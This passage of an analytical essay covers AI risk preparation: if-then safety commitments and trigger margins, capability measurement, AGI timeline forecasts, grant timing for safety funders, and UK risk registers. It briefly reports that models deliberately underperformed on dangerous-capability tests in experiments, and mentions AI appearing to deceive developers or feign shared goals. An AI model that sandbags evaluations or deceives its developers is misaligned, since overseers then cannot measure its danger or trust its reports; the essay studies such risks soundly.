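An even older plan dates from 2019, when OpenAI, then a non-profit, created a company to raise money from investors and capped what they could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and the non-profit would get the rest. OpenAI thought that AGI might create far more wealth than any ordinary company and did not want a few shareholders to keep it all. Investors could easily accept the cap in 2019 because it would cost them nothing unless OpenAI became one of the most successful companies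 in history, but the cap became more expensive to keep as that became more likely.

OpenAI abandoned its cap on investors' profits in 2025. That May its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. In October OpenAI completed a reorganisation that gave investors ordinary shares with uncapped profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, and will get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

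Suppose that the caps would have allowed investors $1 trillion in total, that investors would have been paid before the non-profit, and that the non-profit keeps its 26% stake. If OpenAI eventually produced $500 billion for its owners, the non-profit would have received nothing under the caps and would now receive $130 billion. If OpenAI produced $10 trillion, the non-profit would have received $9 trillion under the caps and would now receive $2.6 trillion, plus the value of the extra shares. The new arrangement is better for the non-profit if OpenAI does moderately well, but much worse in the extreme case that the caps were meant for.

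## Can warning signs replace the assumption of sudden success?

The main alternative to preparing for sudden success is to agree on warning signs and act when they appear. People living beside a river do this when they fill sandbags only once the water reaches a certain mark. If the flood never comes, they have wasted little effort. But the mark has to be low enough to leave time for the work, and it is little use if a dam bursts upstream and the water rises too fast for them to respond.

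In AI, the best-known version of this approach is the if-then commitment, the kind of promise Anthropic built its policy on in 2023. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives an example. A model reaches the trigger, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, if its advice would give a substantial chance (say, more than 10%) of making a chemical or biological weapon to someone with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The developer must then make sure that determined users cannot get the advice and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal the model. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even store it.

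Karnofsky mainly argues that people can accept this commitment without agreeing on when dangerous AI will arrive. Those who expect it soon can expect safeguards soon, and those who expect it late or never should see little burden beyond the testing. Testers also know from the commitment what to look for. A company that expects to reach the tripwire in two years can work out how many security staff it must hire before then.

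Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, did not think voluntary promises would be enough. He hoped companies would try them first, outside auditors would follow, and governments might be able to regulate after about two years. Only part of this has happened. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. It also notes that a few governments have begun to turn such practices into law, but standardised outside audits do not yet exist.

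### How early must the trigger be?

Suppose that a model's capability doubles every d months, and that safeguards are ready L months after a model passes the trigger. L has to include the gap between tests, because a model might pass the trigger the day after a test. In L months, capability grows by a factor of

2^(L/d),

so the trigger must be at least that many times below the dangerous level.

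If a developer tests every three months and needs six months to build safeguards, the total delay L is nine months. If capability doubles every four months, it grows about 4.8-fold in that time, so the trigger must be about 4.8 times below the dangerous level. If a single new model can also be three times as capable as the trend predicts, the trigger must be about 14 times below the dangerous level.

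The table shows the margin for other values, leaving out such jumps.

| Capability doubles every | Lead time of 3 months | Lead time of 9 months | Lead time of 24 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 months | 1.3 | 2.4 | 11 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 4.8 | 64 |
| 1 month | 8 | 512 | 17 million |

A warning sign can come too late if a developer underestimates the speed of progress. A developer that expects capability to double every seven months and needs nine months to respond will set its trigger a factor of 2.4 below the dangerous level. If capability then doubles every four months, it will cross that gap in about five months, and the safeguards will be almost four months late.

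Anthropic's 2023 policy had a margin of this kind. The company measured progress in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing. It planned to test after every fourfold increase and set the trigger about sixfold below the level that worried it. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of the trigger at one test and have four times as much effective computing power at the next, which would leave it a factor of 1.5 below the worrying level. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how society could prepare for very fast progress, estimates that effective computing power for training grows more than tenfold a year. At tenfold a year, a model would cover the remaining factor of 1.5 in about two months.

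Two months is very little time to build strong security, but Anthropic had promised to pause training if its safeguards were not ready. A developer that will actually pause needs only enough margin to run the tests and stop, because its model does not improve while it finishes the safeguards. If it won't pause, the margin has to cover the whole time needed to build the safeguards. Society also needs that full margin if one developer pauses but its rivals continue.

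### What is the trigger measured in?

The formula assumes that dangerous capability can be measured on a scale, but nobody has agreed on one. It is hard to say what it would mean for one model to be 14 times worse than another at helping to make a weapon. Test scores do not provide this scale, since a model that scores 5% is not necessarily a fourteenth as dangerous as one that scores 70%.

The length of the tasks that AI can complete is a more natural scale. METR, the evaluator that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, estimates how long software tasks take skilled people and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its *time horizon*. METR used to estimate that this horizon doubled every seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on METR's 2026 update, puts the recent trend at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. *WeirdML Time Horizons*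 applies the same idea to different machine-learning tasks and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months up to February 2026, with a margin of error of about a month either way. That margin understates the uncertainty because language models estimated how long the tasks would take a human. Still, the two results make four months a reasonable value for d.

This scale became unreliable just as models became more capable. Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the best time horizon had reached about 12 hours, close to the longest METR could measure, a limit that exists because long tasks are expensive to create and check. In the discussion of a critical post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, someone replying on METR's behalf agreed that the horizon of the leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, was beyond what METR could measure accurately. Progress was also uneven.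 *I underestimated AI capabilities again* recounts an earlier median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 had already reached roughly 12 hours early in the year, only two and a half months after its predecessor's release.

Even a perfect measure of time horizons would not measure danger, because a model could be good at long programming jobs and bad at virology. Developers therefore tend to use tests that are strictly easier than the dangerous task. A model that cannot answer questions about laboratory methods probably cannot replace an expert adviser, but correct answers do not show how close a model is to being able to do so. Anthropic faced this uncertainty when its models passed most of the quick biology tests.

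Karnofsky suggests a way to learn more before any model has the dangerous ability. Researchers could give novices a harmless task that resembles part of making a weapon, and let half of them exchange messages with a human expert who stands in for a future AI. The results would show which steps are hardest and how much good advice helps. They could then turn the conversations into quick tests for real models. These tests would make the scale more meaningful, but they would not help if a model deliberately did badly on them. Bengio and colleagues report that models have done this in experiments.

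### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

Yudkowsky has argued that no warning sign will persuade everyone that powerful AI is near. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded. Only 10% did when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. In five of eight groups of three students without actors, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough.

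Yudkowsky attributes this to people's fear of looking foolish. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, which is usually false. But when an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He thought there would be plenty of evidence that AGI was coming, but no signal that would let people react without embarrassment.

One reason warning signs may not be enough is that inventions can seem distant even to the people about to make them. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. These cases are hand-picked, but Yudkowsky's argument requires only that experts sound much the same whether an invention is two or fifty years away, not that they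 are wrong most of the time.

A commenter on the essay compares this to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 rolls just before the one comes up. If AGI depends on a breakthrough that is equally likely in any year, the forecast wait will not get shorter as AGI approaches. Triggers would then be useless, but they can work well if capability grows steadily.

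Another reason is that people can explain each achievement away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned mainly that a machine could play chess without general intelligence. Yudkowsky also describes questioning a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two made tentative suggestions. He concluded that their longer forecasts weren't based on a real model of progress.

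Events have mostly supported Yudkowsky's view that people would not agree on when AGI is close. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists achievements that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including winning at Go, passing a Turing test and creating art. AI has now done all of these, and none of them settled the matter. Yudkowsky imagined that just before AGI arrived, sceptics would still point out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI can now do both, and people still disagree about how close AGI is. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a similar complaint about danger signs, arguing that if people in 2020 had promised to pause when AI seemed to deceive its developers or pretend to share their goals, they would have had to pause by now.

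But he was too pessimistic about whether people would act without an alarm. Governments held a summit on AI safety in 2023, and 16 developers signed safety commitments the following year. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted its work on Astra before it had confirmed how dangerous the model was. None of this required agreement about AGI. To make an if-then commitment, people only need to agree on a particular ability and what to do if a model has it.

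Such a commitment can also act as a small fire alarm. Staff who have agreed in advance to stop at a certain test result don't have to worry about looking panicky when it comes. Another commenter points out that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood, which is an argument for holding drills. But the alarm may work only inside the company that made the commitment. When Anthropic reached a threshold, governments did not respond as it had hoped.

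Yudkowsky concluded that people should start work on AI safety at once. He borrowed a comparison from Russell, that if astronomers learned aliens would land in thirty years, nobody would wait until year twenty-nine to think about it. A sceptic can reply that there is no alarm for an alien invasion either, and that the lack of one is not evidence that aliens are coming. The case for starting now therefore needs separate reasons to expect powerful AI and to think that early work will be useful. The essay does show that waiting for clear signs is a weak plan unless somebody can describe what those signs would be.

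### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a version of this problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks appears slowly. Acting early may mean "entrenching ineffective interventions", while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Rules based on computing power show how early action can go wrong. Some governments used the amount of computing that went into training a model to decide whether it needed extra precautions. Developers then found that they could make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer before answering, which such rules do not count. Waiting is also risky, because major laws usually take years to write and put into effect, while the best models improve noticeably from month to month. Even the people who collect the evidence struggle to keep up. Bengio, Clare and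 Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had to start publishing updates between their yearly reports.

If-then rules are an attempt to escape the dilemma by holding the slow legislative debate early. Legislators can argue now about what to do if a model reaches a certain ability, and the rule imposes little burden until one does. Transformer, a publication about AI, noted that a group of prominent researchers had proposed something similar, a blueprint for "evidence-based policy" that matched possible conditions to responses. The trigger has to suit the harm. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that safety rules apply once a model has shown a dangerous ability, without waiting for the model to go on sale. For unemployment, it warns against waiting for job losses to appear, because workers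 would need the support during the transition.

Some harms have no suitable trigger. Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments fit a small number of distinct catastrophes better than damage that builds up through many lesser incidents, as a chatbot's effect on lonely users might. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* proposes a treaty with such triggers, and one objection raised in response is that countries would race to the threshold and hope they could stop there. If a trigger is set at the last safe point, everyone has a reason to get as close to it as possible, and any measurement error can then take them past it. This is a good reason to set triggers well before that point, but not to reject them.

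### Using the time before a capability spreads

A trigger does not have to prevent dangerous AI if society can prepare before many people have access to it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that governments and companies should put more effort into this kind of adaptation, alongside restrictions on AI itself.

Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the first model with a given ability is usually expensive and only a few companies can build one, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. Toner calls the period between the first model and wide access an *adaptation buffer*. During that period, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They might screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, or help power companies improve their security.

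A rough calculation suggests the buffer might last two to four years. Suppose the first model costs $100 million to train and a criminal group can afford $1 million. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, so the cost would take about four years to fall a hundredfold. Improvements made after the main training may add another factor of three a year, which would shorten the wait to about two years. Toner's own estimate is similar, at a couple of years. But the buffer ends at once if somebody steals the model or a company publishes it.

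Toner would rather use the buffer than try to keep the ability out of dangerous hands forever. As the cost falls, governments would have to watch more and more people, and would still fail. Nuclear weapons are easier to control because they need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Even so, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that enforcement has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Temporary limits make more sense to Toner because they lengthen the buffer. Tests that reveal a coming ability sooner also lengthen it.

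Adaptation works best against misuse by people, which societies have dealt with before. Toner is much less hopeful about AI that escapes human control, because nobody has dealt with machines more capable than people. She also doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new dangers arrived within a few years. And somebody may find a way to make already widely available models much more dangerous, which would leave no buffer of time to adapt.

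### When a trigger is enough

Triggers work only if general ability rises without large jumps, as Google DeepMind assumed in its safety plan. They also need a test that gives warning well below the dangerous level, and people who will act on the result. If these conditions hold, whether a safeguard can wait depends on how long it takes to put in place.

Suppose the best model today is a tenth as capable as a dangerous one. If capability doubles every four months, a dangerous model is about 13 months away. If a single model could also bring a threefold jump, it could be only seven months away. A company that can switch on a filter in a month can safely wait for a trigger. For a law or a vaccine factory that takes two years, the trigger would have to be far below the level AI has already reached, so the planner has to start now, just like someone who assumed sudden success.

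More safeguards will fall into this group if AI speeds up AI research. Companies may be able to test models faster, but many public institutions keep to fixed schedules. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites a key American meeting on a Covid-19 vaccine, held almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator had to announce it at least 15 days ahead. If capability doubled every month and safeguards still took nine months, the trigger would have to be set at 1/512 of the dangerous level. Nobody can measure dangerous capability that finely, so waiting for the warning sign would no longer be cautious.

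## Which arrival date should funders plan for?

A foundation that pays for AI safety work needs some idea of how long its grants have to take effect. If very powerful AI arrives next year, a three-month experiment may still help, but a scholarship for a first-year student will not. Informed people give dates from 2026 to the next century, so forecasts do not settle which date to plan for.

The table below lists some of those dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) comes from the group behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which a race between AI companies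 ends in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives his own forecast and quotes several others.

| Forecaster | What AI can do | Central date |
|---|---|---:|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, in January 2025 | Outthink almost everyone at almost everything | 2026–27 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Program so well that an AI company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI | Mid-2028 |
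| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | The same | Mid-2030 |
| Ord | Double the rate of scientific progress, and take over the world if it had the wrong goals | 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Do all remote work | 2045 |
| Superforecasters | Outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Outperform people at every task | 2047 |
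| AI experts | The same as for superforecasters | 2050 |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Automate all labour | 2116 |

Much of the spread in dates comes from forecasts using different milestones. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave dates 69 years apart for two milestones, and RAND explains that the later one requires employers to use the machines as well as engineers to build them. Even when the definition stays the same, rewording the question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast when one occupation will be automated at one company. The Forecasting Research Institute's far more demanding milestone requires a commercially available system to beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

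The institute's medians are also conditional on arrival before 2100, which the median expert thinks 80% likely. On that condition, the experts give a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so without the condition their median would fall in the late 2050s.

Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same panel, attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the panel's forecasts also fall far short of those of AI company leaders. These leaders see unreleased models, but they also benefit when investors believe powerful AI is close.

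AI came close to one of the panel's nearer forecasts within weeks. In spring 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened and had reached 3.1 before it closed. This rapid progress is some reason to suspect that the panel's later dates are too late. But computers can check much programming work, and progress may be slower in occupations where they can't.

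The AI 2027 team has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing and 2028 by publication, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). His later estimates for the automated programmer in the table went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) makes the dates slightly earlier again and puts actual progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The date in the group's newer scenario, *AI 2040*, is when the team wants humanity to delay superintelligence until, not a revised forecast. Without such a delay, the team expects companies to build superintelligence within one to ten years.

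The simplest of the group's methods shows how sensitive such dates are. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers today, U the factor at which it could replace them, and d the number of months in which u − 1 doubles. The wait in months is then

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates of u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 give about 21 months. Kokotajlo treats u = 1.04 as something like a lower bound, which would give 44 months. So forecasters who agree about the trend can still differ by almost two years because they disagree about how much AI helps programmers now.

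A funder needs the date after which a grant can no longer help. Ord chose his milestone with this in mind. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Broad Timelines*, a commenter objects that the milestone is too vague and that people will argue for years about whether AI has reached it. Ord replies that a precise milestone would also require forecasting how it relates to the deadline for making AI safe. For research on how to supervise AI that does AI research, that deadline may come years before AI outperforms professionals in every office job. Even if the panel's median of 2050 is correct, it could be much too late a date for planning such a grant.

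### Does money do more good if AI comes early?

The usual argument for planning on an early date is that few people will have worked on safety by then, so each of them will matter more. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, after a total of 1,000 researcher-years of safety work, and an 80% chance of arriving late, after 10,000. Suppose also that one more year of work is worth 1/N, where N is the total. The two cases then contribute

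early: 0.2 × 1/1,000 = 0.0002

late: 0.8 × 1/10,000 = 0.00008.

The early case contributes 2.5 times as much as the late case, although it is only a quarter as likely. It would contribute more at any probability above about 9%. The 20% figure is not extreme, since Ord gives about the same chance of transformative AI within five years. A funder who expects AI to come late can therefore still plan mainly for an early arrival.

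The result reverses when a grant yields more than 2.5 times as many researcher-years in the late case as in the early case. For example, a grant that builds up the field by training students or starting a research group might yield three researcher-years in the late case for each one in the early case. The early year is still worth 0.0002, but the three late ones are together worth 0.00024. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which supplies many AI safety researchers and donors, at 10% to 25% a year. At 25%, the community would take about four years to grow 2.5-fold, and at 10% almost ten.

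Ordinary research may still be the better grant. The same money might instead buy one researcher-year of research that is useful in both cases, worth 0.00028 in total. A scholarship that comes too late to help in the early case would have to yield 3.5 researcher-years in the late case to match that.

The example also leaves out differences in the stakes. Forethought, a research organisation, expects a faster takeoff if AI comes early, which would make AI harder to control and give safety work more risk to reduce. But it also estimates that a future in which people keep control would be worth 30% to 50% more if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 instead of 2027, mainly because a few people would be less likely to seize power. These estimates are rough, and they do not change the result here, because adding 50% to the late case raises it only to 0.00012.

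More seriously, money may not buy much extra research at short notice. If a dollar buys less than 40% as many researcher-years in the early case as in the late one, the late case matters more. Forethought doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before 2027, because training researchers and starting projects take time. It concludes that experienced researchers who can begin at once should focus on the early case, while funders probably have more influence if AI arrives around 2035.

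Funders disagree about how tight this limit is. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from the large funder Coefficient Giving, says that a shortage of staff to find and assess projects can leave millions of dollars unspent for another year. A commenter replies that at least five existing organisations could each use another $10 million, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder, hires temporary assessors who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. Coefficient Giving's side answers that some of the apparent gaps have already closed, and that finding founders for organisations that do not yet exist takes much longer. Both can be right, because established groups may be able to absorb millions quickly but not billions.

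Another argument for the early date, made in the leading comment on Ord's essay, is that projects designed for early arrival usually remain useful if AI comes late, while projects designed for late arrival are less useful if it comes early. The commenter also puts a 50% chance on full automation of AI research within five years, so the early case would outweigh the late one even without the neglect argument.

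### Which work is best done early?

Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), considers how the value of work on preventing human extinction and similar disasters depends on when people do it. One reason to wait is that people have trouble seeing far into the future, so someone who works on a distant danger may choose the wrong danger or approach, or do something that others would have done anyway. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

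Other kinds of work are worth more if they come early:

- Changing course, because a movement that is heading the wrong way wastes more effort the longer it continues.
- Lasting improvements in skill or organisation, because people can use them for longer.
- Growth, because money earns returns and recruits find more recruits. Ord thought an early hour of movement-building could produce a hundred later hours of work.
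- Research that has to happen in stages, because adding people does not let them start the second stage before finishing the first. Ord was least sure about this one and knew of few examples where it required more than a couple of years.

Surveys in 2014 put human-level AI around 2040 or 2050. Ord therefore recommended about a decade of setting direction and building capacity, with more specialist research in the decades after that. That first decade is over, Ord's median estimate for transformative AI is now only twelve years away, and researchers can experiment on systems that may resemble the dangerous ones. By Ord's 2014 reasoning, funders should now pay for much more specialist research.

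Ord still thinks that people who work on AI risk undervalue slow projects. A book takes about five years to have much influence, and if there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. Ord guesses that if a project takes five to ten years to produce results and would be someone's best option if AI were far off, it remains the best option about half the time. Ord's examples include the charity Giving What We Can, which grew from two founders to more than 10,000 members in 17 years, and the field of AI governance. Ord picked these successes in hindsight, so they show what slow projects can achieve but not how often they succeed.

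Funders might also save money to pay for AI systems to do research later. Forethought suggests that if takeoff is slow, there could be a period when human-level AI is available and still under control, and a funder could then buy as much skilled labour as it could afford. But some work is feasible only if people begin it before AI progress speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the examples of agreements to share power and reforms of slow institutions.

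### What can go wrong with an early bet?

A funder that spends everything preparing for an early arrival has nothing left if AI comes late. The funder may also learn which projects are worth supporting while it waits, which is a better reason to hold money back than investment returns alone. At 4% a year after inflation, money takes 23 years to grow by the factor of 2.5 needed for the late case in the worked example.

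Reputation is harder to replace than money. Ord expects some people to dismiss the whole subject when 2027 passes without the events of AI 2027, because many news outlets reported the scenario as a firm prediction. In March 2026, Kokotajlo put the chance that AI would match top experts at nearly all mental work by 2028 at only 27%, with an 80% range from 2027 to some time after 2050. AI 2027 described an early case worth preparing for, but the public took it as a forecast. One commenter on Ord's essay thinks the scenario should have used a later year for this reason. Another replies that people should hear about a serious danger that might come soon, even if the chance is below 50%. The second commenter is right about the warning, but naming a single year in the title makes the misunderstanding likely.

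Burnout is another risk. Suppose a researcher works 50% more for two years because AI might be close, then leaves the field exhausted ten years earlier than planned. In the worked example, the extra researcher-year is worth 0.00028 and the ten lost years are worth 0.0008, so the extra work is worthwhile only if the field loses fewer than 3.5 later years of work as a result. Ord compares the task to a race that could turn out to be a sprint or a marathon.

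The argument for an early bet also weakens as more funders make it. If they raise the total early work from 1,000 to 2,500 researcher-years, the early and late cases become equally valuable, even if the late total stays the same. Each funder's best choice therefore depends on what the others are funding. Ord suspects that the AI safety community may already have gone beyond hedging and be betting on an early arrival, but is not sure. A commenter disagrees, having seen almost no reports on how to solve problems other than AI alignment if AI comes soon.

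Funders can also make the same mistake, because they read the same few forecasts. Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from each of the AI Futures Project's three methods for predicting when an automated programmer will arrive, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the group admits that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

Funders' wealth is also correlated with how soon AI arrives. Forethought expects the safety community to be fairly rich if AI comes early, because the community has invested in AI companies. If progress stalls, those investments could crash and leave funders short of money just when they have many more years of work to support. Selling some of the shares would protect a funder against this.

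Toby Ord prefers a balanced portfolio, in which some grants may be useless if AI comes early and others if it comes late. A funder could instead choose grants that are tolerable whenever AI arrives, much as the bridge owner limits the largest regret by building an adaptable deck. But *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists minimising regret instead of maximising impact among the common mistakes. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Ord also accepts that work for early arrival is more neglected and more concrete. A large foundation can hold a balanced portfolio by itself, while a small one can specialise in whatever the others neglect.

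### What do funders say they are planning for?

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, published a clear baseline when it decided to make AI risk a priority. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky was fairly confident in that estimate and highly confident that the chance was at least 1%. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* restates the estimate as at least 10% by 2036.

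Karnofsky considered a 10% chance that AI would arrive by 2036 enough to make the subject a high priority, even though he wasn't predicting that it would. This is how a conservative assumption should work. He based the estimate more on long conversations with a few technical advisers than on surveys, whose respondents he thought were mostly answering off the cuff. One of the advisers was Dario Amodei, whose date is now the earliest in the table.

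The same funder now spends far more and is less specific about dates. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its president, Emily Oehlsen, writes that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years and that she now expects it sooner than she did before, but she gives no probability or median date. The organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

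In 2025 Coefficient Giving also set up a team to work out what to do if AI arrives within a few years. Its other AI teams each cover a topic and plan for a range of arrival dates. Oehlsen thinks most of the work is worth doing even if AI comes late. Several of the largest recent grants make sense whether AI comes early or late, such as more than $70 million over two years for the safety laboratory Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. They pay for work that can begin now, and Coefficient Giving can renew them if AI has not arrived. According to the recruitment post, the organisation responded to shorter timelines by putting more effort into recruiting founders for missing projects. Because of the staff shortage, it had to close a call for proposals to do so.

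EA Funds, which makes much smaller grants, is also in a hurry, but mainly to prepare for the arrival of a wave of donations it expects from people who have grown rich from AI. It is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million since 2017, with a Transformative AI Fund that will mostly give less than $150,000 at a time to new projects. Its announcement cites an argument that the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether there are enough organisations to use the donations, but does not forecast when AI itself will arrive. The donations may not come, so this baseline could fail too, but the fund has little to lose because it began with only about $1 million.

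Public funders get different advice. RAND wants three US agencies to support a wider range of forecasting methods: the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic research, and DARPA and IARPA, which fund defence and intelligence research. It recommends that government planners prepare for several scenarios, including a very early arrival, and decide in advance which signs would make them change course, but it does not endorse a date for them to use. A research agency that followed this advice would publish scenarios and triggers for changing course instead of a probability like the one Open Philanthropy published.

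Applicants would learn more from either than from a statement that AI may come soon. Someone proposing a five-year training programme needs to know whether the funder thinks there is a 10% or a 60% chance that the students will graduate too late. Funders could also publish how much of their spending would still be useful if AI arrived after 2040, so that outsiders can see whether the funders are hedging against an early arrival or betting on one.

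## What do governments take as their planning case?

Many governments choose what to prepare for by listing things that could go wrong, scoring each on how likely and how harmful it is, and planning for those that score highest. The list is called a *national risk register*. The UK is a useful example because it explains how it scores risks and has also published scenarios for the future of AI.

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of a classified assessment. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the register covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst case", the worst plausible version excluding very unlikely extremes. They score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and outside experts review the result. A likelihood score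 of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, and 5 means a chance above 25%.

A pandemic scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood (a 5% to 25% chance). BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article for emergency planners, identifies a pandemic and a loss of drinking water as the most severe risks in the register. A high rank can lead to funding and exercises. The UK Defence Journal's *UK to hold largest home defence exercise in decades* reports £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres, and the government has run the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history.

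### What the ranking leaves out

This method suits floods and power cuts, because officials have past cases to learn from. It is harder to apply to something that has never happened. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) says that the UK's assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials expect to occur less than once in 100,000 years.

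Their sources for this date from 2018 and 2021, and the government's current guide describes different rules. Officials assess malicious risks, such as cyber attacks, over two years and other risks over five. The guide mentions no minimum likelihood. A once-in-100,000-years event has about a 0.005% chance of happening in five years, so it would fit in the lowest band. The classified assessment may still have a minimum, and the rule about unlikely extremes could exclude some of the same cases.

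A two-year limit can still hide a growing danger. Suppose terrorists have a 0.2% chance of causing a disaster with AI in each of the next two years, and a 3% chance in each of the three years after that, as AI improves. The chance over two years is 0.4%, which scores 2 for likelihood. Over five years it is about 9%, which scores 4, the same as a pandemic. Officials who looked only two years ahead would start too late on any safeguard that takes longer than that to build.

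For AI, how the UK Government classifies risks matters more than the time limit. An *acute* risk is a distinct event, such as a flood, that needs an emergency response. A *chronic* risk gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. The government treats AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and assesses it separately in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 such risks. Departments must also consider how AI could worsen acute risks, for example by making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch.

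AI could do gradual damage or cause a sudden disaster, and the government has considered both. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, explains that the technology department has its own AI risk register, which includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI. But an internal register does less to prepare other departments, local responders and businesses than an acute risk's entry in the national register, which gives them a worst case to plan around.

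The government can partly answer this criticism because it also prepares for consequences that many emergencies share. A hospital without electricity needs a generator whether a storm or an AI agent caused the power cut. But someone also has to stop the agent, and generic emergency planning doesn't specify who should do that or what they may legally do.

### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

Ranking AI high in the register would not solve the problem by itself. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's register from 2008 to 2020, so officials had put the right kind of disaster first long before Covid-19. But their worst case was based on influenza, as the Cabinet Office acknowledges in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues point out that the preparations did not allow for people spreading the virus without symptoms.

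Suppose, for illustration, that each infected person would infect three others, and officials isolate everyone as soon as they feel ill. If 10% of infections come from people without symptoms, each case leads to 0.3 new ones and the outbreak dies out. If 40% do, each case leads to 1.2 new ones and the outbreak keeps growing. Preparing to isolate more sick people would not help, because officials already isolate all of them. The planners of Castle Bravo had a similar problem when they added safety margins to a predicted fallout cloud that had the wrong shape.

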